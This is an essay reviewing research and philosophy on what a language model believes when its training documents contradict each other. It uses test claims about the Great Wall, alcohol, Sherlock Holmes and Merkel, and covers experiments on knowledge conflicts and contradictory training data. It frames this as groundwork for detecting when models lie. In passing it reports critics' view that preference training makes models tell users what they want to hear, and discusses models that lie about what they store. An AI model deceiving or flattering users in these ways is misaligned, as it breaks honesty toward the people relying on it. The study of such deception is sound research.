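# Defining what a language model believes when its training text contradicts itself

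## Contradictory training text and why lying depends on belief

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, called its training corpus. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The documents in a corpus contradict one another because some repeat errors that others correct, some are fiction, and some were true when written but are now out of date. A model trained on them can produce false sentences as fluently as true ones.

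People usually call a statement a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so someone who repeats an error in good faith is not lying. Detecting lies by a language model therefore requires an account of what the model believes, which is hard to give when its training text contradicts itself.

### How a model learns from text

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model generates text. The model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of computations called layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, then uses a small neural network to transform each token's numbers. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The model uses the last token's activations in the last layer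 to compute a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a longer text, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

A model computes new activations for each text, but its weights, the numerical settings that govern the computation, stay the same from one prompt to the next. A model's stored knowledge is the information it can produce from its weights without finding it in the prompt.

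Training sets the weights. Developers feed the model the opening of a document, compare its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights slightly so that this token would get a higher probability next time. They repeat this across the corpus. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that training makes small as

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)]

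where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a document x, and E is the average over documents from the corpus. The formula has no term for truth. Suppose that 70 of every 100 documents with a certain opening continue with a false statement and 30 with its correction. A model that gives the false continuation probability q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. If nothing else in the opening tells the two groups of documents apart, a model that favoured the truth more than the corpus does would predict the corpus worse.

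Contradictory claims usually appear in different contexts. A claim that is likely under the heading "Amazing facts" is less likely under "Popular myths", so a model predicts better if it can recognise the kind of document and the kind of author. A base model, the product of this first stage of training, has learned only to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story that a base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he is after the same job. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of both what Linda wrongly assumes and what is true in the story.

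A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if a developer writes the prompt as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and has the model continue with the assistant's lines. Companies then train the model further on such dialogues. In one common method, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Marks and colleagues write that the qualities rewarded include accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness. Herrmann and Levinstein are more critical, saying that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear.

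### Where false outputs come from

Since a base model fits its corpus, it can copy the corpus's mistakes. Kalai and colleagues describe this as "garbage in, garbage out". To find the origins of models' false outputs, *HALoGEN* (2025) searched training corpora for the names of software packages that models had invented. In one case, about 72% of these names appeared there.

Other errors have no such source. When models invented meetings between historical figures, the same search seldom found the two names together in any document. Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors of this sort would remain even if every document were correct. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday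 questions wrong. The origin of an error matters to whether the model is lying, because an invented birthday may not contradict anything the model has stored, and so may have no contrary belief behind it, while a copied error often has its correction somewhere in the same corpus.

Later training removes some of the errors that a model copies from its original corpus. Kalai and colleagues list common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors it reduces. The model's answers therefore change even though the original corpus stays the same.

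### Four test claims

Four claims will serve as test cases from here on, and for each of them the documents conflict for a different reason.

"The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is a common error, often corrected. Scientific American's *Is China's Great Wall Visible from Space?* quotes a 1932 *Ripley's Believe It or Not!* cartoon that made the claim, and adds that Chinese elementary school textbooks long described the wall as visible from space. Astronauts' reports and debunking articles contradict the Moon claim. NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005) quotes Alan Bean of Apollo 12, who said that no man-made object is visible from the Moon. The related claim that the wall is visible from low orbit is less clear-cut, since a few astronauts have reported seeing it in the right light. Counting the sentences that contain the Moon claim would be a poor way to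 find out what the corpus supports, because an article that corrects the error normally states it first.

Experts disagree about the claim "Moderate drinking lengthens life". The 2010 US dietary guidelines, quoted in the National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025), linked moderate drinking to lower mortality among middle-aged and older adults. The review similarly associated moderate drinking with lower all-cause mortality than never drinking, with moderate certainty, according to Lowry's *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* (2024). A second group, whose study the US government had also commissioned, published the opposite conclusion in June 2026. Katherine Keyes, a member of that group, said it saw no protective effect even at low levels, according to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *New Research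 Links Even Low Alcohol Consumption to Cancer, Heart Disease*.

Part of the dispute is about which deaths to count. Ungar and Swenson (2026) report in *New study recommends 1 alcoholic drink per day* that the second group looked only at deaths attributable to alcohol, while the National Academies' committee looked at deaths from any cause. Also, saying that drinking is associated with longer life is a weaker claim than saying that it lengthens life. Researchers therefore have no agreed answer to use when marking a model's answer true or false.

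"Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" is a claim from Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, beginning with *A Study in Scarlet* in 1887, and films, quizzes, fan sites and tourist guides repeat it. Reference works state that Holmes never existed, and histories of the street note that its house numbers did not reach 221 when the stories appeared. Most of these authors would not disagree with each other, because the sentence is true in the stories but false of Victorian London, and its wording does not show which one a writer means.

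News reports and encyclopedia entries from 2005 to 2021 correctly state that Angela Merkel is Chancellor of Germany. Later documents mostly deny this implicitly, by giving the title to someone else. For example, Shukla (2026), in *Is Germany’s leader Friedrich Merz doomed as far right wins again?*, calls Merz the Chancellor without adding that Merkel is not. Neither group of documents is mistaken, but they seem to contradict each other when their dates are missing.

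Claims of the last two sorts are common enough to cause problems for people who build tests. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) collected 20,871 claims that professional fact-checkers had judged. The verdict was false for 60% of them and true for 8%. The other 32% fitted neither label and included satire, outdated truths, and mixtures of true and false.

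### The problem as an argument

The difficulty for lie detection can be set out in steps:

1. A speaker lies only if the speaker believes the statement to be false. (Definitions of lying differ in what else they require.)
2. For many claims, the training corpus contains documents that assert the claim and documents that deny it.
3. Training teaches the model to predict documents of both kinds.
4. So the corpus alone does not show whether the model believes the claim, believes its denial, or believes neither.
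5. So the corpus alone does not show whether a model that makes a false statement is lying.

An assistant might tell a user that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The same training corpus is compatible with three explanations of that answer. If the model believes the astronauts' account, the answer may be a lie. If it believes the cartoon's claim, the answer is an honest error. If it has settled on neither, the answer looks more like a bluff.

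None of this shows that models have no beliefs. Some critics conclude that they have none, arguing that a system built only to predict sequences cannot really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses the goal of a process with the means of reaching it. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text, since many authors know what they are writing about. Whether any model does so is an open empirical question, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge. Their reply refutes the critics' inference but not step 4, because even a model that sorts claims into true and false might misclassify the one about the Great Wall.

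Step 4 is easy to miss because "what the model believes" can be taken to mean three different things. The first is the claim that appears most often in the corpus, which one could in principle find by reading every document. The second is everything the model can produce across all possible prompts. The third is what the model takes to be true. Only the third is belief, and what it amounts to in a language model is a question for theories of belief.

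Bashlovkina and colleagues found that a language model often wrote explanations for false claims that contradicted what it appeared to know. They asked a version of Google's PaLM-2 for the capital of each of the 193 member states of the United Nations, and it consistently gave the right answer for 190. For each of those 190, they made up a false claim naming another city in the same country, such as "Munich is the capital of Germany", and asked the model to explain why it was so. The model wrote such an explanation in about 70% of cases. (The model itself did the grading, and human checkers found its grades right 85% of the time.) Few people would conclude that the model believed these claims, since it had given the right answers when asked directly, and the requests to explain took the false claims for granted.

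The most frequent version of a claim in the corpus is no more reliable as a guide to what a model believes. On the fact-checkers' claims with a clear verdict, the smallest of three PaLM-2 models scored a balanced accuracy of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, and the largest scored 0.80. If the three learned from much the same text, as models of one family usually do, then the text did not determine their answers. Agreement with fact-checkers is also not the same as honesty, because a model that believes the myth about the wall and repeats it is honest but inaccurate.

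### Conflict in the corpus and conflict with the prompt

A model's training documents may contradict each other, so that it stores incompatible versions of a fact. A user's prompt may also contradict what the model has stored. Researchers have often studied this second kind of conflict, which is more convenient.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, deliberately created a conflict of the first kind. They wrote short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 people they wrote two versions that differed in one detail, either the university or the employer, and another 1,000 people had a single biography. They trained a language model further on the whole set, and a second copy on the same set without the contradicting versions. They then checked which next word the activations favoured at each layer. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, both copies' predictions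 became steadily more certain through the middle layers. From about layer 40, the predictions kept becoming more certain in the copy trained without contradictions, but became less certain in the other. Three further models showed the same pattern.

Disagreement between documents can therefore leave a trace in a model's activations, even when the prompt doesn't hint at it. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary corpora. When Pham and colleagues altered activations to switch a model from one version of a claim to the other, they succeeded much less often with real-world facts than with the invented biographies.

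Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied conflict between a model's stored knowledge and its prompt. They gave 31 models a false statement followed by a question, such as "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?", and recorded whether the models answered with the stored capital or the one in the prompt. On average, the models gave the stored capital in 30% of cases, but the rate depended heavily on wording. For Qwen3-14B, it changed by 95 percentage points when the researchers replaced the question with a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of".

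Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, varied the false statement instead of the question. Across 18 models, a command such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" was more persuasive than "My brother believes the capital of France is London". They also found that larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, tend to go along with the prompt less. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same effect of size but no uniform effect of later training. Later training raised how often models answered with the capital they had stored by 41 points in one version of the Ministral-3 models, and lowered it by 10 points in the Qwen3 models. An answer of "London" is thus weak evidence that a model has changed its belief about Poland, since it may only be continuing from the user's premise.

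The Merkel claim can produce either conflict. If a model's corpus ends in 2020 and a user mentions Chancellor Merz, the prompt contradicts the model's stored knowledge. If the corpus runs to 2026, it contains both the old reports and the new ones, so it contradicts itself regardless of the prompt.

Lying is easier to study when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training than when the training text contradicts itself. If the false sentence is in the prompt, an experimenter can delete it and ask again to see what the model answers without it. Fouilhé and colleagues did this and found that some of the smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no answer of their own to override when they followed the prompt. An experimenter cannot delete a contradiction in the training text this way, because both versions have already shaped the weights, and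 any wording of the question may favour one of them.

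## What would make a state of a language model a belief

An experimenter who cannot delete either of two contradictory versions from a model's training must infer which one the model believes from its behavior or its internal workings. Which kind of evidence counts depends on what a belief is. Philosophers developed several accounts of belief with people and animals in mind, and applying them to the same language model can lead to different conclusions.

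### Accounts of belief

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if its behaviour is complex enough that beliefs and desires explain it best. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the view as one on which a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Its inner workings do not directly matter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, in which one treats the system as a rational agent and predicts what such an agent would do. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) points out that people take this stance casually all the time, for instance when they say that a phone thinks it is in the car park.

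Behaviour alone is seldom enough to identify a belief, because it also depends on desires. Someone who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. Interpreters therefore need a further rule. Donald Davidson proposed the principle of charity, under which an interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly right. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that this applies to easy questions first. An interpreter of an unknown language would start with whether there are chairs in the room and leave monetary policy for later. David Lewis, in a 1974 paper that they quote, thought that an interpreter should also expect the mistakes that the interpreter would have made with the same evidence and training. If a model had read the *Ripley's* cartoon about the Great Wall and none of the corrections, Lewis's rule would lead us to expect the error, while Davidson's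 would give us no particular reason to.

Dispositionalism, a close relative of interpretationism, holds that an agent believes a claim if it is disposed to behave as if the claim were true. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has proposed a behavioural test of whether a language model, when asked directly about a claim, consistently states it or something to the same effect. He also suggested the word "belief*" for a state that shows up in a model's behaviour and reasoning but implies no conscious experience. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adopts his test and checks whether models' answers are logically consistent. For example, a model that agrees that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird should also agree that blackbirds have wings. Models from three companies often passed, though Ward and colleagues concede that answering questions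 gives only limited evidence of belief.

A model's answers are especially poor evidence of its beliefs if it might be lying. A model that had stored the astronauts' account that the Great Wall can't be seen from the Moon, but told every user that it can, would seem from its answers to believe what it said. A dispositionalist can reply that answers are only some of the relevant behaviour. If the same model were planning a photography session on the Moon, it might leave the wall off its list of subjects.

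Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief is an internal state that represents a claim and plays the right part in causing what the system thinks and does. On this view, a model could say one thing and believe another. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest looking for such states in a model's weights and activations. The weights could hold standing representations, as a person's memory holds facts they are not thinking about, and the activations could hold the ones in use.

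Goldstein and Levinstein think that models have internal representations, but are less sure that models behave in the way belief requires. They are not very worried by the objection that models can only produce text, since some already control robot arms, and a person who lived entirely through text would still have beliefs. They worry more that small changes in wording can produce very different behaviour, and they offer two possible replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or there might be one agent with a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, that often says what it does not believe. So if a model affirms the Moon claim in one conversation and denies it in the next, it might have no belief on the matter, or be two agents that disagree, or be one agent that lied once. An interpretationist would need to see much more of its behaviour to choose between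 these.

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look for beliefs in a model's internal computations. They argue that behaviour reveals less about models than about people, partly because a model cannot collect the winnings from a bet, whereas researchers can read and alter every number a model computes. They were writing about models that did no long-term planning. Agents that browse the web and run code provide more behaviour to interpret, but telling a lie from an error by reading their answers is no easier.

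### Whether a text predictor can believe anything

Some researchers doubt that a language model could have beliefs at all. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' small talk. Then one islander invents a catapult and writes about it. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not understand the message, because it had never seen anything on land. Goldstein and Levinstein find the case unclear, because a clever enough octopus might form hypotheses about what makes the islanders write as they do, much as scientists infer the existence of things too small to see.

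Shanahan argued that a bare language model has no beliefs about the world. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model continues with "Neil Armstrong". Given "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it continues with "the Shire", and given "Twinkle twinkle", with "little star". A reader sees a fact, a truth about a novel and a line from a nursery rhyme, but the model has produced likely words in all three cases. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is therefore not the same as knowing where Burundi is. On this view, a bare model contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopedia does. Shanahan added that the holder of a belief about the world must be able to revise it in the light of evidence from the world, and a bare model has no access to such evidence.

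Levinstein and Herrmann replied in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that a system's goal does not determine how it reaches that goal. An investor who cares only about profit, for example, still needs beliefs about companies to make money. They did not claim that predicting text must produce beliefs. Biologists and philosophers have described conditions in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage or having any beliefs is a handicap.

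Some evidence suggests that a model trained only to predict text can also represent what the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could tell from its activations whether each square held a black piece, a white piece or no piece, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the lists included no false reports of games, so the result doesn't show what happens when documents disagree.

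In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that the earlier argument was about when the word "belief" fits without caveats. It was never meant to show that a language model is "just" a predictor and so cannot have beliefs. The word originally applied to creatures that find things out and then act differently. A person asked whether a pot is full can go and look, whereas a bare model is completely passive and a simple chatbot can talk but not look. The word fits better as developers add vision, the ability to fetch web pages or run code, and finally a body.

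The investor example does not answer this later version, which is about what a system can do rather than the purpose of its training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do learn from new information within a conversation, even though their weights stay fixed. That meets part of the demand, but a model also adjusts to new information when it accepts a user's word that London is the capital of France, and Shanahan's pot example requires a way to check such information.

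The investor example also proves less when a corpus contradicts itself, because training rewards a model as much for tracking the error of authors who repeat the cartoon's claim as for tracking the truth. A model might therefore distinguish the two versions without taking either to be true.

### Carrying information and believing

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that belief differs from other ways of carrying information or representing the world because its standard of correctness is truth. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife, and a model that gives correct answers might be like the snow. Even if the model's internal states represent the world, they need not be beliefs. Imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant also represents something, but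 it isn't defective if it is false, whereas a belief with the same content would be.

By this standard, Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models generally have no beliefs. The internal states of a base model are supposed to help it fit the training text, and a simple but false picture of the world would serve that purpose if it fitted the text better than the true one. Further training can change this if people reward truthful answers, because the model's states are then also supposed to be true. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings could have the same effect, as could a corpus that developers had deliberately selected for truth. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human ratings may only tie a model to what the raters believe, since a rater who had learned the myth about the Great Wall from an old textbook would reward answers that repeat it.

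One objection to their verdict on base models is that human belief also evolved as a means to survival and reproduction, and yet a false belief is still defective. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training to predict text can select for states that track the world. If it does, truth could be the standard for those states even though prediction is the standard for the whole model. The disagreement is about whether a part can have its own standard when it arose because it was useful to the whole.

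Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model ought to be coherent depends on what it is trained to do. Humans should have consistent beliefs, even when their evidence conflicts, because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. A base model is supposed to capture its text, which is full of contradictions, so requiring consistency would go against its purpose. Training for truthfulness gives a model the aim of truth, so it should then be consistent.

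To extend this to degrees of belief, they need a definition of a model's credence in a claim p. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities that it gives to all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "indeed", to get a(p). The probabilities of all the ways of dissenting add up to d(p). The credence is then

cr(p) = a(p) / (a(p) + d(p))

Suppose a model is asked about the Moon claim and gives assent a probability of 0.54, dissent 0.06, and evasive replies 0.40. Its credence is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06), or 0.9. The definition works for any claim, but Hofweber and colleagues say that it captures only the belief a model reveals in its answers. It fails for a model that has learned to lie, and they leave open whether anyone can make sense of a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces.

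A proof by the philosopher James Joyce shows why a truth-seeking model should have coherent credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and also 0.7 that it is not. Its inaccuracy can be measured by assigning 1 to the true claim and 0 to the false one, then adding the squared differences between these values and the model's credences. Whichever claim is true, the total is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. A model with a credence of 0.5 in each claim would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so it would be more accurate in either case. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are more accurate in every possible case.

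It is hard to tell whether an assistant that gives contradictory answers has failed to be rational or has succeeded in learning a contradictory corpus. To distinguish the two, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text whose degree of contradiction they control. In related work that they summarise, a model's probabilities appeared to follow the amount of contradiction in its training text.

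### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein also expect beliefs to be coherent, but they treat coherence as part of what makes a state a belief. If a model gives contradictory answers about the Great Wall, Hofweber and colleagues might consider it an irrational believer, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein would consider it less of a believer to the extent that its answers conflict.

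Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks a claim as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model uses to produce its text. Their four criteria for recognising such a state are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. If no state in a model meets them well, they think there is little point in saying that the model has beliefs. They think no single criterion is enough, and for each there are cases that meet it without being beliefs.

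**Accuracy.** On questions where the model should know the answer, the tags should mostly be right. We attribute beliefs to a model to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs would not explain it. But an accurate reading of a system may not be a reading of its beliefs. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* describes a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man makes excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's predictions. All his information comes from his uncle, but the forecasts are not his uncle's beliefs, since the uncle buys shares according to his own bad predictions. Similarly, a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, could give accurate answers that are not the model's beliefs.

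Coherence requires that a model that tags "Paris is in France" as true also tag "Paris is not in France" as false, and that it treat two wordings of the same claim alike. Otherwise a researcher could not say what the model's view was. Researchers can apply this criterion without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a researcher can still check that the model does not tag both "the number is even" and "the number is odd" as true. However, many properties besides truth are coherent. A model could consistently track what is true in an imaginary world where Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. Even the property of being both true and commonly believed passes a simple test of coherence, because the probability that a claim has this property and the probability that it lacks it always add up to 1.

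**Uniformity.** The same kind of tag should work for cities, numbers and people's qualifications. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement mainly on practical grounds, because it lets researchers test their method where they know the answers and then use it where they don't. They acknowledge that a model that tagged claims differently in each subject might still have beliefs in some sense. A tag can also be uniform without marking belief. For example, a model might tag whatever textbooks assert, in the same way for every subject, while treating textbooks as one more kind of document to imitate.

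The **use** condition requires the model to rely on the tag when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry in the rain. If a researcher alters its internal state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" is tagged as false, and it then recommends a newspaper, the tag probably influenced the recommendation. Beliefs guide action, so a tag that had no effect on the model's output would not help explain what the model does. But models also rely on representations of what other people believe. In the story of Linda and David, a model needs to use Linda's false assumption to write her letter. Herrmann and Levinstein try to exclude such cases by requiring that the model use the tag "in a role appropriate for belief". They admit that this is difficult to check, because no one understands a model's overall procedure well enough to say what all its parts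 are for.

Together, the criteria rule out more than any one does alone. What most people believe, for example, is a good guide to many facts, but it is not fully coherent, because a majority can accept each of two claims without a majority accepting both. A tag for what a careful encyclopedia would say is harder to rule out, because it would be accurate, fairly coherent and uniform, and a model would use it constantly. It would agree with a tag for truth on almost all settled questions.

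### Accuracy when the documents conflict

Researchers can apply the accuracy criterion only where they know the right answer and have good reason to expect that the model has learned it. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this excludes much of philosophy and economics, forecasts, and any science that is not fully settled. They give the claim that most people won't benefit from taking multivitamins as one unusable example. "Moderate drinking lengthens life" is unusable for the same reason. The Moon claim is usable however many documents repeat it, because experts agree that it is false. The Holmes claim becomes usable once the test specifies fact or fiction, and the Merkel claim once it specifies a date.

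A model can still be wrong about a usable claim. The criterion allows for some false beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein plan to look for them once they have a method that works for true ones. The plan depends on uniformity. Suppose a method correctly identifies what a model believes about capitals and arithmetic, and then shows that the model tags the claim about drinking as true. This reveals a belief only if the model handles disputed medicine the same way it handles capitals. The method might instead have found a tag for what encyclopedias say. Testing it on settled claims would not have exposed that mistake, and disputed claims have no known answers to test it against.

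Another standard is whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence. This is close to Lewis's rule, and Herrmann and Levinstein grant that it may be more appealing philosophically. Developers could train a model only on falsehoods, and if it drew sensible conclusions from them, it would be odd to say it had no beliefs just because those conclusions were false. The standard also covers disputed claims. A model that had read both groups of alcohol researchers might reasonably have a middling credence that moderate drinking lengthens life, and we could assess that credence before the dispute was settled.

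Herrmann and Levinstein reject reasonableness as a working criterion for two reasons. First, it is much harder to test than truth, because no one can say which falsehoods a reader of most of the good text on the internet ought to believe. Counting the documents that support a claim doesn't settle this, since a thousand copies of one cartoon are not a thousand pieces of evidence. Second, true beliefs lead to success, and merely reasonable ones may not. The second reason is convincing for capital cities and arithmetic, but less so for disputed claims, where no one can yet check whether a model's answer was a success.

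They make an exception for models trained on specially prepared text, where reasonableness may be the more useful standard. In the invented biographies that Pham and colleagues wrote, for example, nothing favours either version of a person's life, so a reasonable reader would be about evenly divided. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* suggests doing something similar in the prompt, by telling the model that an urn contains six yellow balls and four purple ones and that someone draws one at random. The right credence that the ball is purple is 0.4, whatever its actual colour. The right credence in a claim about moderate drinking can't be calculated this way, because people who have read the same studies disagree about how much weight each deserves.

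## What a model learns when its documents disagree

A trained model assigns some probability to each version of a disputed claim, even if no one can say what the right credence would be. Which version gets the highest probability could depend on how often each one appears, whether the false versions agree with one another, how reliable the sources are, and whether one version appears many times late in training. Researchers have tested all four factors by deliberately putting contradictions into training text, mostly with models far smaller than commercial ones.

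### Copying the proportions

A model predicts its corpus best when its probabilities equal the corpus's proportions, which researchers call matching frequencies. A model that does only this does not favor true answers over false ones, but its most probable answer can be true even when most documents are wrong. Suppose 40% of documents give the correct date of a battle and the other 60% are split evenly among ten wrong dates. The model assigns the correct date a probability of 0.4 and each wrong date 0.06. If the 60% all gave the same wrong date, the model would assign that date 0.6, and its most probable answer would be wrong.

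Many experiments compare the probability of the correct answer with that of a single wrong one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, explains why this can mislead. Suppose that half the solutions to a problem are right, and the wrong half take N equally common forms. A model that only copies frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/N. With ten kinds of error, the correct solution is ten times as probable as any single error, even though right and wrong solutions have the same total probability. Adding more kinds of error would widen this gap even if half the solutions were still right.

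Krestnikov avoids the problem by adding up the probabilities of all the errors that could have appeared:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error N))

A model that copies frequencies scores 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5 with ten errors, and the same with any other N. A share clearly above 0.5 therefore means the model favours the correct solution by more than its frequency explains.

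An experimenter who writes the corpus knows these frequencies exactly. They are harder to establish in ordinary text, partly because a model can often infer a fact from documents that never state it, as *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out.

### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Krestnikov trained language models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random slips, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov gave all the solutions the same format because earlier work had found that models trained on conflicting texts tend to follow the more formal text.

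The table gives the results for models of four sizes, measured in parameters (weights). A share of 50% means no preference. The third column shows how often the model rated the correct solution as more likely than the one random error in the corpus.

| Parameters | Correct share against random errors | Correct solution beats the one random error | Correct share against a consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
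| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models favoured correct solutions over random errors by nine percentage points. The pairwise test in the third column gives a margin of 37 points for the same model, and suggests that the smaller models also strongly prefer correct solutions.

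Small models give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their low shares do not mean that they favoured the errors in their training text. In a related test, models trained only on correct solutions gave those solutions a share of 64.1% at 3.5 million parameters and 99.7% at 86 million. Krestnikov also built a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a right solution or a wrong one. On that corpus, the share of correct solutions against random errors was 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million, so the result for the largest model holds on both corpora.

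The correct solutions had no advantage over solutions that followed a consistent false rule, at any size. Their shares fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among problems whose solutions had equal length, the shares ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. After reading both versions equally often, a model had learned the false algebra about as well as the true algebra.

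This also affected the solutions the models wrote to 500 test problems. The 86-million-parameter model trained with random errors got 52.8% right, and the one trained with consistent errors got 35.5%. Some of that gap could arise without any preference for truth, because random errors split their probability among different wrong answers and leave the correct answer the most probable, as in the example of the battle.

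Krestnikov tried something similar with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the altered copies every name had a fixed replacement, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mixture of real and altered text gave the real version of a new paragraph the higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of cases, depending on their size. They did not tend to favour the real world over a consistently relabelled one. Krestnikov also tested random replacements, but that test was inconclusive because a paragraph can go wrong in too many ways to add up all the errors.

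When a consistent error was more common than the truth, the models favored the error. The smallest model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one for 72% of problems when 60% of the training solutions were false, and for 90% when 80% were false. This comparison is fair because each problem has only one false solution. Scattered errors had to outnumber the truth by far more to have the same effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution a 20% share, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%.

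### Why scattered errors lose ground

Krestnikov's original explanation was that training favours whatever a model can store compactly. One rule of algebra covers thousands of problems, but the model has to memorise each random error separately. If this explanation is right, a false rule as simple as the true one should do equally well, and a more complicated false rule should do worse. Two experiments seemed to confirm this, but Krestnikov has withdrawn both as evidence.

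The first experiment used several false rules, choosing one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's success in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share against all the errors together barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The rise in pairwise success came entirely from dividing the errors' probability between two answers.

The second experiment kept to one false rule but made it longer. The rule multiplied two numbers correctly and then added an amount from a fixed list of 1 to 64 entries. As the list grew, the correct answer's share in the 86-million-parameter model rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the single false answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all the answers the rule could have produced. The model had not learned the long list and had spread its probability over many wrong answers, so comparing the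 correct answer with just one of them overstated how strongly the model favored it.

A third experiment points to predictability instead. Krestnikov trained larger models on several corpora and chose the false answers differently in each. In one, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten amounts to add, so a model could learn to predict the error. In another, he picked the error at random from a wider range of false answers, averaging about 17.5 per problem. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% when errors were random and 43.4% when they were predictable. When the choice among the ten amounts depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same difference between random and predictable errors.

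The correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the false answer that the digit picked out, so the result does not show that a predictable error beats the truth. The correct answer's low share against all the errors might also mean that the model was less certain about the arithmetic, and the two corpora did not contain exactly the same problems. Krestnikov concludes only that training leaves false material in place when it has a consistent or learnable pattern.

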